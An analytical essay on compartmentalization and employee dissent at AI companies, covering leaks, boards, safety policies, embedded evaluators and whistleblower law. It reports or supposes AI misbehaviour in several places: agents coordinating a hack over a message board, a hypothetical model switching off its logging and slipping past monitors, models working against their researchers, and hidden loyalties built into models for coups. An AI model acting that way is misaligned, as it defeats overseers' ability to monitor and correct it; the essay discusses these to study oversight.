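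Leaks can also lead to more leaks. Employees who hear less from their leaders rely more on the news to learn what their company is doing, so each leak becomes more useful to them, and some will feel more justified in leaking. The leaders then have even more reason to keep quiet.

### The people who spoke anyway

Secrecy rules have not silenced staff at AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signers from OpenAI. Two years earlier, only four current OpenAI employees had signed *A Right to Warn*, all anonymously.

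Signing the two letters didn't carry the same risk, so the comparison exaggerates the change. *A Right to Warn* accused companies of silencing their staff, while *Pacing the Frontier* asked for help from the government, and by September some of the companies' chief executives were calling for a slower pace. Being one of 394 signers is also much safer than being one of four. Still, if a company's employees were thoroughly afraid, hundreds of them wouldn't sign a letter saying that its main business may need to slow down.

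In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gaming with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models. NPR reported that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision. Anthropic couldn't fire Coxon for speaking out because he had already quit, but several people still working there publicly endorsed his concerns. Their support is better evidence of free debate at Anthropic than his resignation is.

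OpenAI staff also seem to have changed what the company did. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company away from resisting AI regulation and the candidates who supported it, and toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and then, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Brockman's decision to drop his $25 million donation is also consistent with staff influence. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

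A White House official, however, called OpenAI an incredible partner, and the employees have reason to overstate their influence. OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that the company's positions depend on how fast its own technology is improving. Other people close to the companies said that executives had adapted to a political backlash and now wanted to shape rules they could no longer prevent. All of these pressures favored the same change, so nobody outside can say how much of it came from the staff. But the staff probably had some effect, because they are so expensive to replace. In 2025 the most sought-after researchers received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep them.

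The October firings didn't end the criticism either. In November more than two dozen sources described the debates about unreleased models to Mills. Some had direct knowledge of what releasing the models would mean, and said they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Others were split, some believing that researchers could solve the control problem and some wanting the companies to stop training new models.

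Mills's sources were anonymous, whereas Korbak and Balesni had used their names in September. This difference isn't clear evidence of the chilling effect, because Korbak's posts gave opinions, while Mills's sources described confidential test results, which few employees would ever discuss on the record. The two months also differ in other ways. The November story shows that some people still talked after the firings, but not whether fewer did or whether they had become more careful.

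### What did the critics know?

Many of the best-known critics had unusually good access to information and to powerful people. Korbak had studied why it had become harder to monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models. Balesni was talking to board members about limits on such models. Wang had been able to read an executive's email. Their experience is useful evidence about whether informed people can speak safely, but it provides very little about whether an ordinary engineer gets the facts.

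It isn't clear that Coxon relied on secrets when he spoke out about the race between companies, since anyone who reads the news can form a view about it. Likewise, an engineer on a product team could sign *Pacing the Frontier* after reading about the Hugging Face break-in, without having seen any internal test results.

The changes at OpenAI that staff take credit for also concerned matters that were already public. Newspapers covered the political group's activities, and anyone could read the bills in Illinois and California. Compartmentalization hardly mattered to those arguments, because the staff knew roughly as much as their leaders did. Secrecy affected the argument over the Pentagon contract much more, because employees had only a summary of the terms.

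It is hard to draw conclusions from this pattern because outsiders hear about public disputes more often than private ones. For example, an OpenAI safety researcher could have stopped a dangerous training run by privately showing a test result to a few people, and no journalist would know. But the researcher would have needed access to do this, so such cases don't contradict the claim that access matters.

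Critics also need to be able to bear the consequences of speaking up. A famous researcher who loses her job can expect several offers within days, but a recruiter or a junior engineer on a work visa can't count on that, and may know something just as important. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter had far more signers than there are star researchers, which suggests that dissent isn't confined to a famous few. But signing a popular letter is about the easiest way to disagree, and all leaders learn from it is what employees want.

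There is good evidence that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic can argue publicly about the general direction of their companies, sometimes with results. The evidence about dissent that depends on restricted facts comes mostly from anonymous sources and from people in trusted positions, some of whom no longer hold them.

### Counting people who say nothing

Stories about people who spoke out can't show how many others kept quiet. Finding that out requires surveying a sample of employees, including those who never post on X.

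Silence is common in ordinary companies. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people who worked in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. About 85% said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses, most often because they feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers. The sample was small and the question covered a whole working life, so the figure can't be applied to any particular company. Still, employees in other fields keep quiet too, which is a reason not to blame secrecy rules for all the silence at an AI company.

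A survey at an AI company would have to distinguish employees who are afraid to disagree from those who don't know enough to disagree. The question "Do you feel free to disagree?" wouldn't distinguish them, since Lena could honestly answer yes. It would be better to ask about the four conditions for informed dissent: whether employees knew about the last major release before the company decided on it, whether they had seen the test results or only a summary, whether they could discuss the results with people on other teams, and whether they knew how to reach whoever made the decision. A fifth question could ask whether they had held back a concern that the rules allowed them to raise.

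Frightened employees may not answer that last question truthfully, even if the company promises anonymity. Randomized response, a statistical method from 1965, offers a way around this. Each employee flips a coin in private, then answers yes if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. A yes can't get anyone into trouble, because the coin may have landed heads.

The company can still work out the total. Half of the employees answer yes because of the coin. If *x* is the share who have really held something back, the share of yes answers should be:

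½ + ½*x*

If 60% answer yes, then *x* is 20%. This protection makes the estimate of how many people keep quiet less precise. With 400 answers, the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, compared with about four for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. A company that had asked the same question before and after October 2026 could still have found out whether a large share of its staff had become more afraid.

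## Does compartmentalization leave strategic judgment to a few leaders?

In most companies, a small group of leaders makes the strategic decisions, whether or not employees know the facts and feel free to mention them. A chief executive can approve a release that every employee opposes. But secrecy might prevent other people from judging whether the decision is a good one.

Some researchers think this will become dangerous as AI improves. Suppose Juniper, the secret project at Lena's company, produces a model that can do most of the company's research. Twenty people know this, but most of them know only their own part, and only the chief executive and two vice presidents have seen the test results, the budget and the security reports together. The three decide to use the new model to build its successor. They may have misread a test result, but nobody else has seen enough to point that out.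 Their own shares would be worth far more if the successor beat a rival's, and nobody can ask whether that influenced them. They also consult the new model about everything from research plans to handling critics, while Lena works with the model that the company sells to the public.

Compartmentalization creates a small informed group almost by definition. Whether that group makes worse or more selfish decisions is a separate question, as is whether private use of the best models puts it further and further ahead.

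### Too few people to notice a mistake

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, worries mainly that developing AGI in secret would lead to mistakes. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer because they will fear being shut down, a public backlash and rivals speeding up. Until they announce it, only leaders, security staff and a few teams in an internal silo would know what the latest models can do. A few dozen people would check whether the models are trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and some executive branch officials would read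 the reports and decide which worries to take seriously.

Kokotajlo lists decisions that this group might face. One is whether to pursue a redesign that might let people monitor a model's reasoning, but might also take a lot of time and money and make the model weaker. Another is whether to let the security team use the model to find out which employees are leaking. A third is whether the model should obey or report a company's leaders if they seem to have become corrupt. In that last case, the leaders would be making the rules for their own oversight.

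His example of the few dozen people doing the checking was OpenAI's Preparedness team. OpenAI dissolved that team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). It isn't clear whether fewer people now do the work.

Kokotajlo estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem. How much that helps depends on how hard a flaw is to spot. The table shows the chance that at least one person notices a particular flaw in a model, assuming that everyone who studies the model works independently and is equally likely to notice it.

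| People studying the model | Flaw that each has a 5% chance of noticing | Flaw that each has a 0.1% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 79% | 3% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Thirty people would probably catch the easier flaw, so adding thousands more would help little with it. The thirty would almost certainly miss the harder flaw. These figures overstate the benefit of openness, because outsiders know less about the model and people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Somebody also has to persuade the leaders. Kokotajlo accepts that the same few people would still decide and hopes only that they would hear a wider range of arguments first.

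He used to oppose openness because he thought it would set off a race that the most reckless company would win. He now thinks that companies are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China will find out about a secret American project even if the American public doesn't. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He concedes that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner, and says he isn't confident about any of this. His comparison leaves out rival American companies, which don't have a spy agency's resources and might learn a good deal from published test results.

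### How far ahead the insiders could get

A company can give a new internal model to all its employees, to selected teams or to a few leaders. Stix and colleagues describe how each choice affects oversight. If everyone has the model, people with many kinds of expertise can encounter its faults. Restricting it to certain teams reduces the risk of misuse but makes it harder for others to find out what those teams use it for. If only a few leaders have it, little or no meaningful oversight remains. In the strictest arrangement they consider, the chief executive has access but the board doesn't.

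They also calculate how quickly insiders could pull ahead. They start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third every year. Suppose that an internal model speeds up research so much that the requirement falls to a ninth every year. The time *t* that it takes to make a normal year's progress is then given by:

9^*t* = 3

At the faster pace, a normal year's progress would take half a year. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but it is a doubling. At triple the speed, the requirement would fall to a twenty-seventh in a year, and a normal year's progress would take four months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. At the faster pace, a six-month delay would leave the public as far behind as a year's delay does now. If Lena judged her company's plans by the model it sells, she would be relying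 on a model less advanced than the one it has internally.

Keeping a model private also means fewer people might notice tampering. Stix and colleagues cite xAI's Grok 3, whose standing instructions at one point told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer apparently confirmed this. Outsiders could catch the instruction because Grok was a public product. If only a handful of executives had used it, they might have been happy with the answers.

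### Workers who can't refuse

Other researchers are more worried about deliberate abuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed many people to cooperate. The report describes three ways AI could remove that need. Political or military leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty into models that other people use, for example in military robots. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to models that are better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

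Secrecy would matter a lot to a plot that relied on hidden loyalties or private capabilities, because both lose much of their value once others discover the loyalties or get the same model. It would matter less to a ruler who openly replaced officials with obedient AI systems.

The argument about cooperation also applies inside a company. In 2018, Google's leaders had to deal with nine engineers who refused to build a security tool for military work. AI workers might not refuse, and Stix and colleagues note that companies could train them not to strike. Suppose a project that most people would think wrong needs 100 engineers, each with a 3% chance of refusing or telling someone. The chance that at least one of them does is 95%. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only five people, the chance falls to 14%. This is the same calculation as for leaks of company secrets, but here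 a leak would protect people outside the project. A company that gives fewer people access to a project to keep out spies therefore also makes it easier to hide wrongdoing.

Leaders haven't reached that point, since they still pay enormous sums to keep their best researchers. AI workers also might not obey them. Stix and colleagues worry just as much about models that secretly pursue their own goals, in which case leaders would lose control along with everyone else. A model trained to refuse harmful requests might also refuse them when they come from its maker. That depends on who trains it and whether anyone outside the leaders' circle can inspect the training.

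### The silo in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes compartmentalization at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In January 2027, OpenBrain limits knowledge of its newest model's full abilities to the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen government officials. Chinese spies also know, and China steals the model a month later. In May, the government demands security clearances for anyone working on the models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and employees who sympathize with AI safety and so might become whistleblowers, but one spy remains. Losing these employees does the company little harm because AI does so much of the work.

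In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that the latest model is working against them, and they urge the leaders to stop using it. The leaders hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In October, someone leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and the public learns that the model exists. The government sets up a committee to oversee the company jointly with its leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off after employees protest.

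This is a forecast written as a story, and it can't show that any of it will happen. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step was the writers' best guess at what would come next. In a note added in November 2025, they said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The story also depends on one company dominating the American industry. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) contrasts this with the situation at the start of 2026. If several companies were closely matched, no chief executive would have as much power as OpenBrain's.

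The story still helps show what secrecy does. OpenBrain's worried researchers meet all four conditions for informed dissent, but they fail because the evidence is ambiguous and the leaders are afraid of losing the race. Secrecy does harm by giving the company a reason to remove people who would have agreed with the researchers, and by keeping outsiders uninformed until the leak. The protests complicate the view that staff are a check on leaders, because OpenBrain's employees use their influence to keep the chief executive in place.

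### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave answers in between, for example that it would vary by company.

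The most common reason participants gave for expecting secrecy, in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Participants in ten interviews mentioned scarce computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, so selling that computing to customers would be a waste. But participants in ten interviews also mentioned the pressure to earn revenue and please investors, and participants in three doubted that a company could keep its lead secret for long.

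These numbers are a rough guide at best. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% took part. Participants weren't chosen at random, ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, and only seven worked at a leading AI company at the time. One researcher developed the themes alone, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the answers to this question into categories. The study's abstract gives a different count, with 17 of 25 expecting systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. The wording is different, but the gap suggests that the count depends heavily on how the answers are sorted. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and Mills's report a year later that Anthropic and OpenAI were already holding back much stronger models is better evidence than any forecast.

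A bigger problem with using the study to argue about compartmentalization is that participants generally used "internal" to mean unavailable to the public. A company could refuse to sell a model and still give it to every employee, in which case Lena would know what it could do.

The interviews also contain some evidence of open debate. Every interviewee who worked at a leading company said that colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself. One was impressed that leaders raised the dangers themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. But staff can discuss the subject in general terms without secret information, so these discussions aren't evidence that staff know how close their own company is to building such a system.

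### What boards know

A board of directors is supposed to check the chief executive even when employees can't. Helen Toner was on the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman in November 2023. In May 2024, she said on a podcast that Altman had made the board's job very difficult for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying, according to Fortune (2024). Her best-known example was that the board learned about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT on Twitter.

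Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board by then, replied that he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting these issues. He also cited an independent review that found the old board had not fired Altman over concerns about product safety or security. That finding does not show whether OpenAI had told the old board about ChatGPT, which is a separate question from why the board fired Altman. OpenAI's managers may simply not have thought ChatGPT important enough to mention, since the company launched it quietly, as a model that "interacts in a conversational way" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

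Toner's complaint about safety is harder to explain that way. She said Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made a similar accusation under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati was right.

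The safety board had been left out of at least one earlier decision. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had approved the model, according to press reports that Senator Warren's office (2024) cited in a letter to Altman. Her office asked for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and when someone could overrule the veto, which would also be useful to an employee with an objection.

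None of this is compartmentalization in the ordinary sense, because no reasonable need-to-know rule would exclude directors from information about a company they are responsible for. Toner and Murati accuse one man of not being candid. That can happen at a company without tents, but tents make it harder to discover. A suspicious director might check an executive's account with an engineer, but with tents the engineer may not know the facts or may think she isn't allowed to share them. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing his security memo with the board.

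The directors then withheld information themselves, announcing that Altman had not been consistently candid but giving the staff almost no details. Employees threatened to quit, Altman came back within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Toner and her colleagues had the legal power to fire him, but they were asking hundreds of people to accept the decision without the facts. As in *AI 2027*, the leader's dependence on his staff helped keep him in his job.

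### Control without secrecy

Anthropic's ownership rules show that a few people can control a company without hiding anything. Fortune described the rules in October 2026, when the company filed to go public. The seven co-founders' holding company owns one special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the choice of directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would keep control unless fewer than three of them remained in the holding company for 90 days.

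Openness and concentrated control can exist together. Every Anthropic employee can read about the company's voting arrangement, and its chief executive talks to staff unusually frankly. Yet if Anthropic abolished all its secrecy rules, the founders would still have 50.1% of the vote and public shareholders would still have almost no say.

By Toner's account, OpenAI's board was in the opposite position in 2022, able to fire the chief executive but unaware of what he was launching. Secrecy directly affects only information, not formal power, but it can still weaken the people whose job is to restrain a leader. For example, the trust can elect directors who would resist a reckless release, but those directors have to know enough about the model to recognize that the release is reckless.

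Owners and executives make the big decisions at nearly every company, so secrecy can't be the main reason a few people make them at AI companies. More plausibly, secrecy makes those few people harder to correct.

### The case for keeping access narrow

Some researchers would accept that drawback because each additional person with access to a powerful model might misuse it. Companies make versions of their models for research that comply with any request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues warn that a rogue employee could use such a model to cause harm, or could tamper with training so that later models stay loyal to that employee. Despite their worries about concentrated power, they recommend tiered access based on need and possibly on security clearance. If one person in 1,000 would seriously misuse a model, a group of 1,000 employees with access has a 63% chance of including at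 least one such person, compared with 2% for a group of 20.

But narrow access excludes many people whom the company could probably catch misusing a model and leaves a few whom it probably couldn't. A junior engineer who misuses a model has to get past managers, security staff and access logs, while a chief executive can choose the managers and may be able to switch off the logs.

Compartmentalization may also do little against the most capable spies. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says security experts at major AI labs have told him that the Chinese government has probably penetrated their companies already and could take anything it really wanted. The experts are unnamed and Kokotajlo has a strong view, so the claim needs caution. If it is right, compartmentalization keeps information from Lena without protecting it from the Chinese government, though it would still stop ordinary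 thieves and most rivals.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because using a model is different from knowing about it. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, but he doesn't want terrorists to have the weights. Stix and colleagues want cleared employees to see information about a model's abilities and safeguards. They disagree about how much detail is safe to share, since rivals could also use a full account of what a model can do to learn what is worth trying.

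### How to tell secrecy from authority

Nobody has measured how much secrecy adds to executives' ordinary power. Someone with access to a company's records could look for the following evidence.

| What to examine | Suggests that secrecy matters | Suggests that executive authority explains the result |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to secret and open projects under the same leaders | Leaders change the open projects more often | Leaders overrule staff about equally often on both |
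| Cases in which staff learn a hidden fact and the public doesn't | The plan changes | The plan goes ahead |
| A period when tents loosen but owners and managers stay the same | Internal criticism changes more plans than before | It changes about as many |
| A change in voting control while access rules stay the same | Staff and directors have about as much influence as before | Their influence rises or falls |
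| Decisions that leaders later regret | Someone outside the tent had the missing fact | People inside gave a clear warning and the leaders rejected it |

The public cases suggest that both secrecy and leaders' authority can leave strategic judgment to a few people. OpenAI changed its Pentagon agreement within days of publishing some of the terms, so it probably mattered that few people had seen them earlier. Google signed its own Pentagon deal a few hours after hundreds of employees had objected in writing, which looks more like leaders using their authority. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't clearly support either explanation, because nobody has shown that a secrecy rule kept the early warning from the leaders of the response.

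Leaders are also likely to hide the projects they care about most, and they might ignore objections to those projects even if everyone knew about them. A fair comparison would therefore need secret and open projects of similar importance. Cases in which a secret spread through the staff without reaching the press would be especially informative, but outsiders rarely hear about them. In those cases, leaders would face informed employees without also facing reporters, customers and Congress.

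## How can a company keep secrets and still hear informed objections?

To make a proper case against the release, Lena needed to know that the model sometimes switches off its own logging. She didn't need its weights or training method, which are what a rival would pay for. People can usually judge a strategic decision without such secrets if they know what a model can do, how it behaved in tests and what the company plans to use it for.

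The two kinds of information overlap a little, since rivals learned something just from seeing that o1 worked. But a company can often report a test result without revealing the details that would help a thief.

### One memo in two versions

Suppose Lena's chief executive will decide on March 10 whether to release Juniper. The project team writes a full memo for the 20 people cleared to know about the project and an edited version for all 1,000 employees.

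| Full memo | Staff version | What staff lose |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive decides on March 10, and the release committee takes comments until March 8 | The same | Nothing |
| A new training method, explained over two pages, cut costs by 70% | A new method cut costs a lot, and we think rivals are six to twelve months behind | They can't check the estimate of the lead |
| Juniper switched off its logging in 40 of 1,000 long tasks | The same | Nothing |
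| The commands it used, and the names of the two monitors that missed them | Two of our five monitors missed this, and we have changed both | They can't check whether the changes work |
| A named bank will pay $30 million a year to have Juniper review loans | A large bank will use it to review loan applications | They can't tell whether the money explains the hurry |
| Two named testers, out of six, want a four-week delay | Two of the six testers want a four-week delay | They don't know whom to ask |

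If a report says Juniper switched off its logging "in 40 of 1,000 long tasks," a cautious editor might change that to "rarely." The change would do very little for security, and it would hide the scale of the problem from staff. At that rate, if customers gave Juniper 10,000 long tasks a day, it would switch off its logging about 400 times a day.

If each reader has a 1 in 5,000 chance of passing the staff version to a reporter, the chance that somebody does is about 18%. A leak would embarrass the company and reveal the date and a little about the customer to competitors, but nobody could build Juniper from it. The company should share the two pages on the training method only with people cleared to see them, because leaking those would do much more harm.

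The bigger weakness is that the people editing the memo probably want the release to go ahead. They can cut an awkward result and call it sensitive. One safeguard is to make them write down who could misuse the information in each cut, and how. Someone outside the project should then read both versions and have the authority to restore cuts.

### What Anthropic lets its staff read

Anthropic has published unusually detailed rules on this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role to protect secrets such as training techniques. The policy has always given staff more access to information about risk, but the extent of that access has changed twice.

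| Period | What all regular-clearance staff get | What a smaller group gets |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (version 2.2) | Summaries of reports on models' dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, without highly sensitive details | Minimally redacted reports |
| February to July 2026 (versions 3.0 to 3.3) | Complete Risk Reports | Nothing extra |
| From July 8, 2026 (version 3.4) | Minimally redacted Risk Reports | Complete reports, for at least 200 employees |

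The first row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and the others from the text and change log of version 3.4. Ordinary staff now get less than they did in the spring of 2026 but apparently more than in 2025.

Anthropic explained the July change by saying that some information may be "material to our risk assessment" and also sensitive enough to need "greater internal compartmentalization," especially as the company grows. It thus accepts that most employees may lack a fact that matters to the assessment. Outsiders can't compare the two versions, so it's hard to say how often this happens.

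Two hundred people is a large group to trust with such a secret. If each person had a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, it would probably get out. Anthropic may trust its employees more than that, or think having many readers is worth the risk. Under the policy, Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Employees who have read the full report can object if they think the public version leaves out that much. But the policy sets only a minimum number of readers, with no rule about who picks them. A chief executive who wanted less criticism could choose 200 people who seldom disagree.

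The timing is less helpful to a dissenter. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, but it promises staff only the final versions, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of the policy) have already approved. Someone in Lena's position might read about a model after the company had started using it. Anthropic also asks for internal feedback on drafts, though the policy doesn't guarantee that everyone sees one. After approval, the chief executive must send the report and that feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so an employee who comments on a draft can reach people with the power to overrule the chief executive.

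Anthropic has also improved its system for reporting violations of the policy. In 2025 staff could report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about that officer. Version 3.4 adds at least one other recipient, an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and the board hears every quarter about all reports, including unfounded ones. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help those who are afraid of embarrassing themselves with a formal accusation.

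But these reports are about broken rules. Anthropic could follow its policy and still make a bad decision, such as releasing a model too early or signing an unwise contract. In a footnote to the policy's 2025 version, it promised separate ways to raise any issue related to the policy, including the overall risk of its models. The list of governance commitments in version 3.4 doesn't repeat that promise.

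### Reviews before staff can use a model

A review gate is a point where a project must stop until someone approves the next step. It can help dissent simply by letting people know when a decision is coming. OpenAI's safety review before staff use is one such gate, and another comes before public release.

OpenAI is also trying to make the reviewers' reasoning easier to check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error with rewards). Ideally, this would be a full safety case, with evidence for every claim. If Lena's company claims that its monitors would catch Juniper misbehaving, a tester who has seen two monitors fail can point to the exact step that is wrong, which is much better than a general complaint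 about haste. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star," so its current documents may fall well short of a full safety case.

A safety case only improves debate among the people who can read it, and reviewers may be too close to the people they review. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards. The company's top leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The procedure may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026, according to eWeek, that the original framework, written mostly in 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

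Similarly, Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to extend safety case reviews, which it already used for public launches, to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework leaves decisions to the company's governance bodies and doesn't promise ordinary employees a copy of the review.

Reviews also need enough time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a hash of each new model version with an outside auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that shows whether two files are identical but can't be turned back into the model. For a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, the company could then use that version only for safety testing. The auditor gets only the fingerprint, so the risk of a leak is tiny. The waiting period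 would also give informed employees time to object, provided the company told them it had begun.

### Outsiders who can read the records

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two people from METR and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, look at its internal records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26. The investigators had at most 37 days, since that is how long before publication OpenAI connected the attack to its models. They found that the agents had used their message board to coordinate the hack.

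OpenAI published its own technical report at about the same time as the outsiders' report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed both in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and had little self-criticism about decision making or safety culture, while the outsiders' report was full of alarming detail. He is one reader, and often a critic of OpenAI, but the comparison is useful because both reports covered the same incident. It suggests that a company's staff can learn more from an outsider's account than from management's.

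Once the outsiders' report was public, any employee could also legally read and discuss it, despite the company's compartments. It may have arrived in time to affect a decision, since eWeek reported in August that OpenAI hadn't said when it would resume its largest reinforcement learning run. The report required giving only three more people access. Even if each had a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, together they would add at most about 3 percentage points to the yearly risk of a leak.

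The investigation had considerable limits. Its authors called it "brief," according to NPR. It examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Someone who wanted to change how OpenAI is run would also have needed an equally thorough account of why the warning in May didn't reach the leaders of the July response. The investigation also took place after the damage. And in October OpenAI fired the employee who had been the investigators' technical contact, which may make the next contact more cautious.

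The assessment program that OpenAI announced in November is meant to start before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, because it arose much earlier in development. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people are now spending four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine their own safety controls in training, in testing and in use by staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

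These assessors can see things that most employees probably can't, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, but they can publish less than they see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

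That last right is valuable because readers learn from a refusal where to look. But a worried employee can't count on the assessors to pass on her account, so she would do better to point them to a log or test result they can check for themselves.

Assessors also need to be independent. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports exclude organizations with a financial stake in Anthropic and teams whose success depends entirely on working with companies like it. Anthropic may send different sections to different reviewers, as long as someone outside the company sees each one. This protects secrets but could create a hidden profile among the reviewers.

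The fixed terms are another weakness. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating urgent problems. Terms of four months and six weeks are a start, and OpenAI describes this as a first phase.

A company could also let a few of its own employees read everything. They would know the systems better than outsiders and could start immediately. At Lena's company, adding five such reviewers to a tent of 20 would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 18% to 22%, assuming each person has a 1% chance of leaking. The reviewers could meet the testers regularly, as scientists met at the Los Alamos colloquium, but without Groves's ban on discussing schedules. Under RAND's strictest security level, nobody can work in more than one of the top compartments, so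 a company at that level would need to exempt the reviewers. The chief executive shouldn't set their pay or be able to fire them without the board's agreement.

### What whistleblower laws cover

An employee whose objections go unheard inside the company may want to take them to the government. The law on such reports is changing quickly, and it protects some employees much better than others.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has protection | What they may report |
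|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | It has no whistleblower section, but the state's general law protects employees, former employees and contractors | Under the general law, illegal activity or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
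| EU Whistleblower Directive | Applies to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants, among others | Breaches of the AI Act, including reasonable suspicions |
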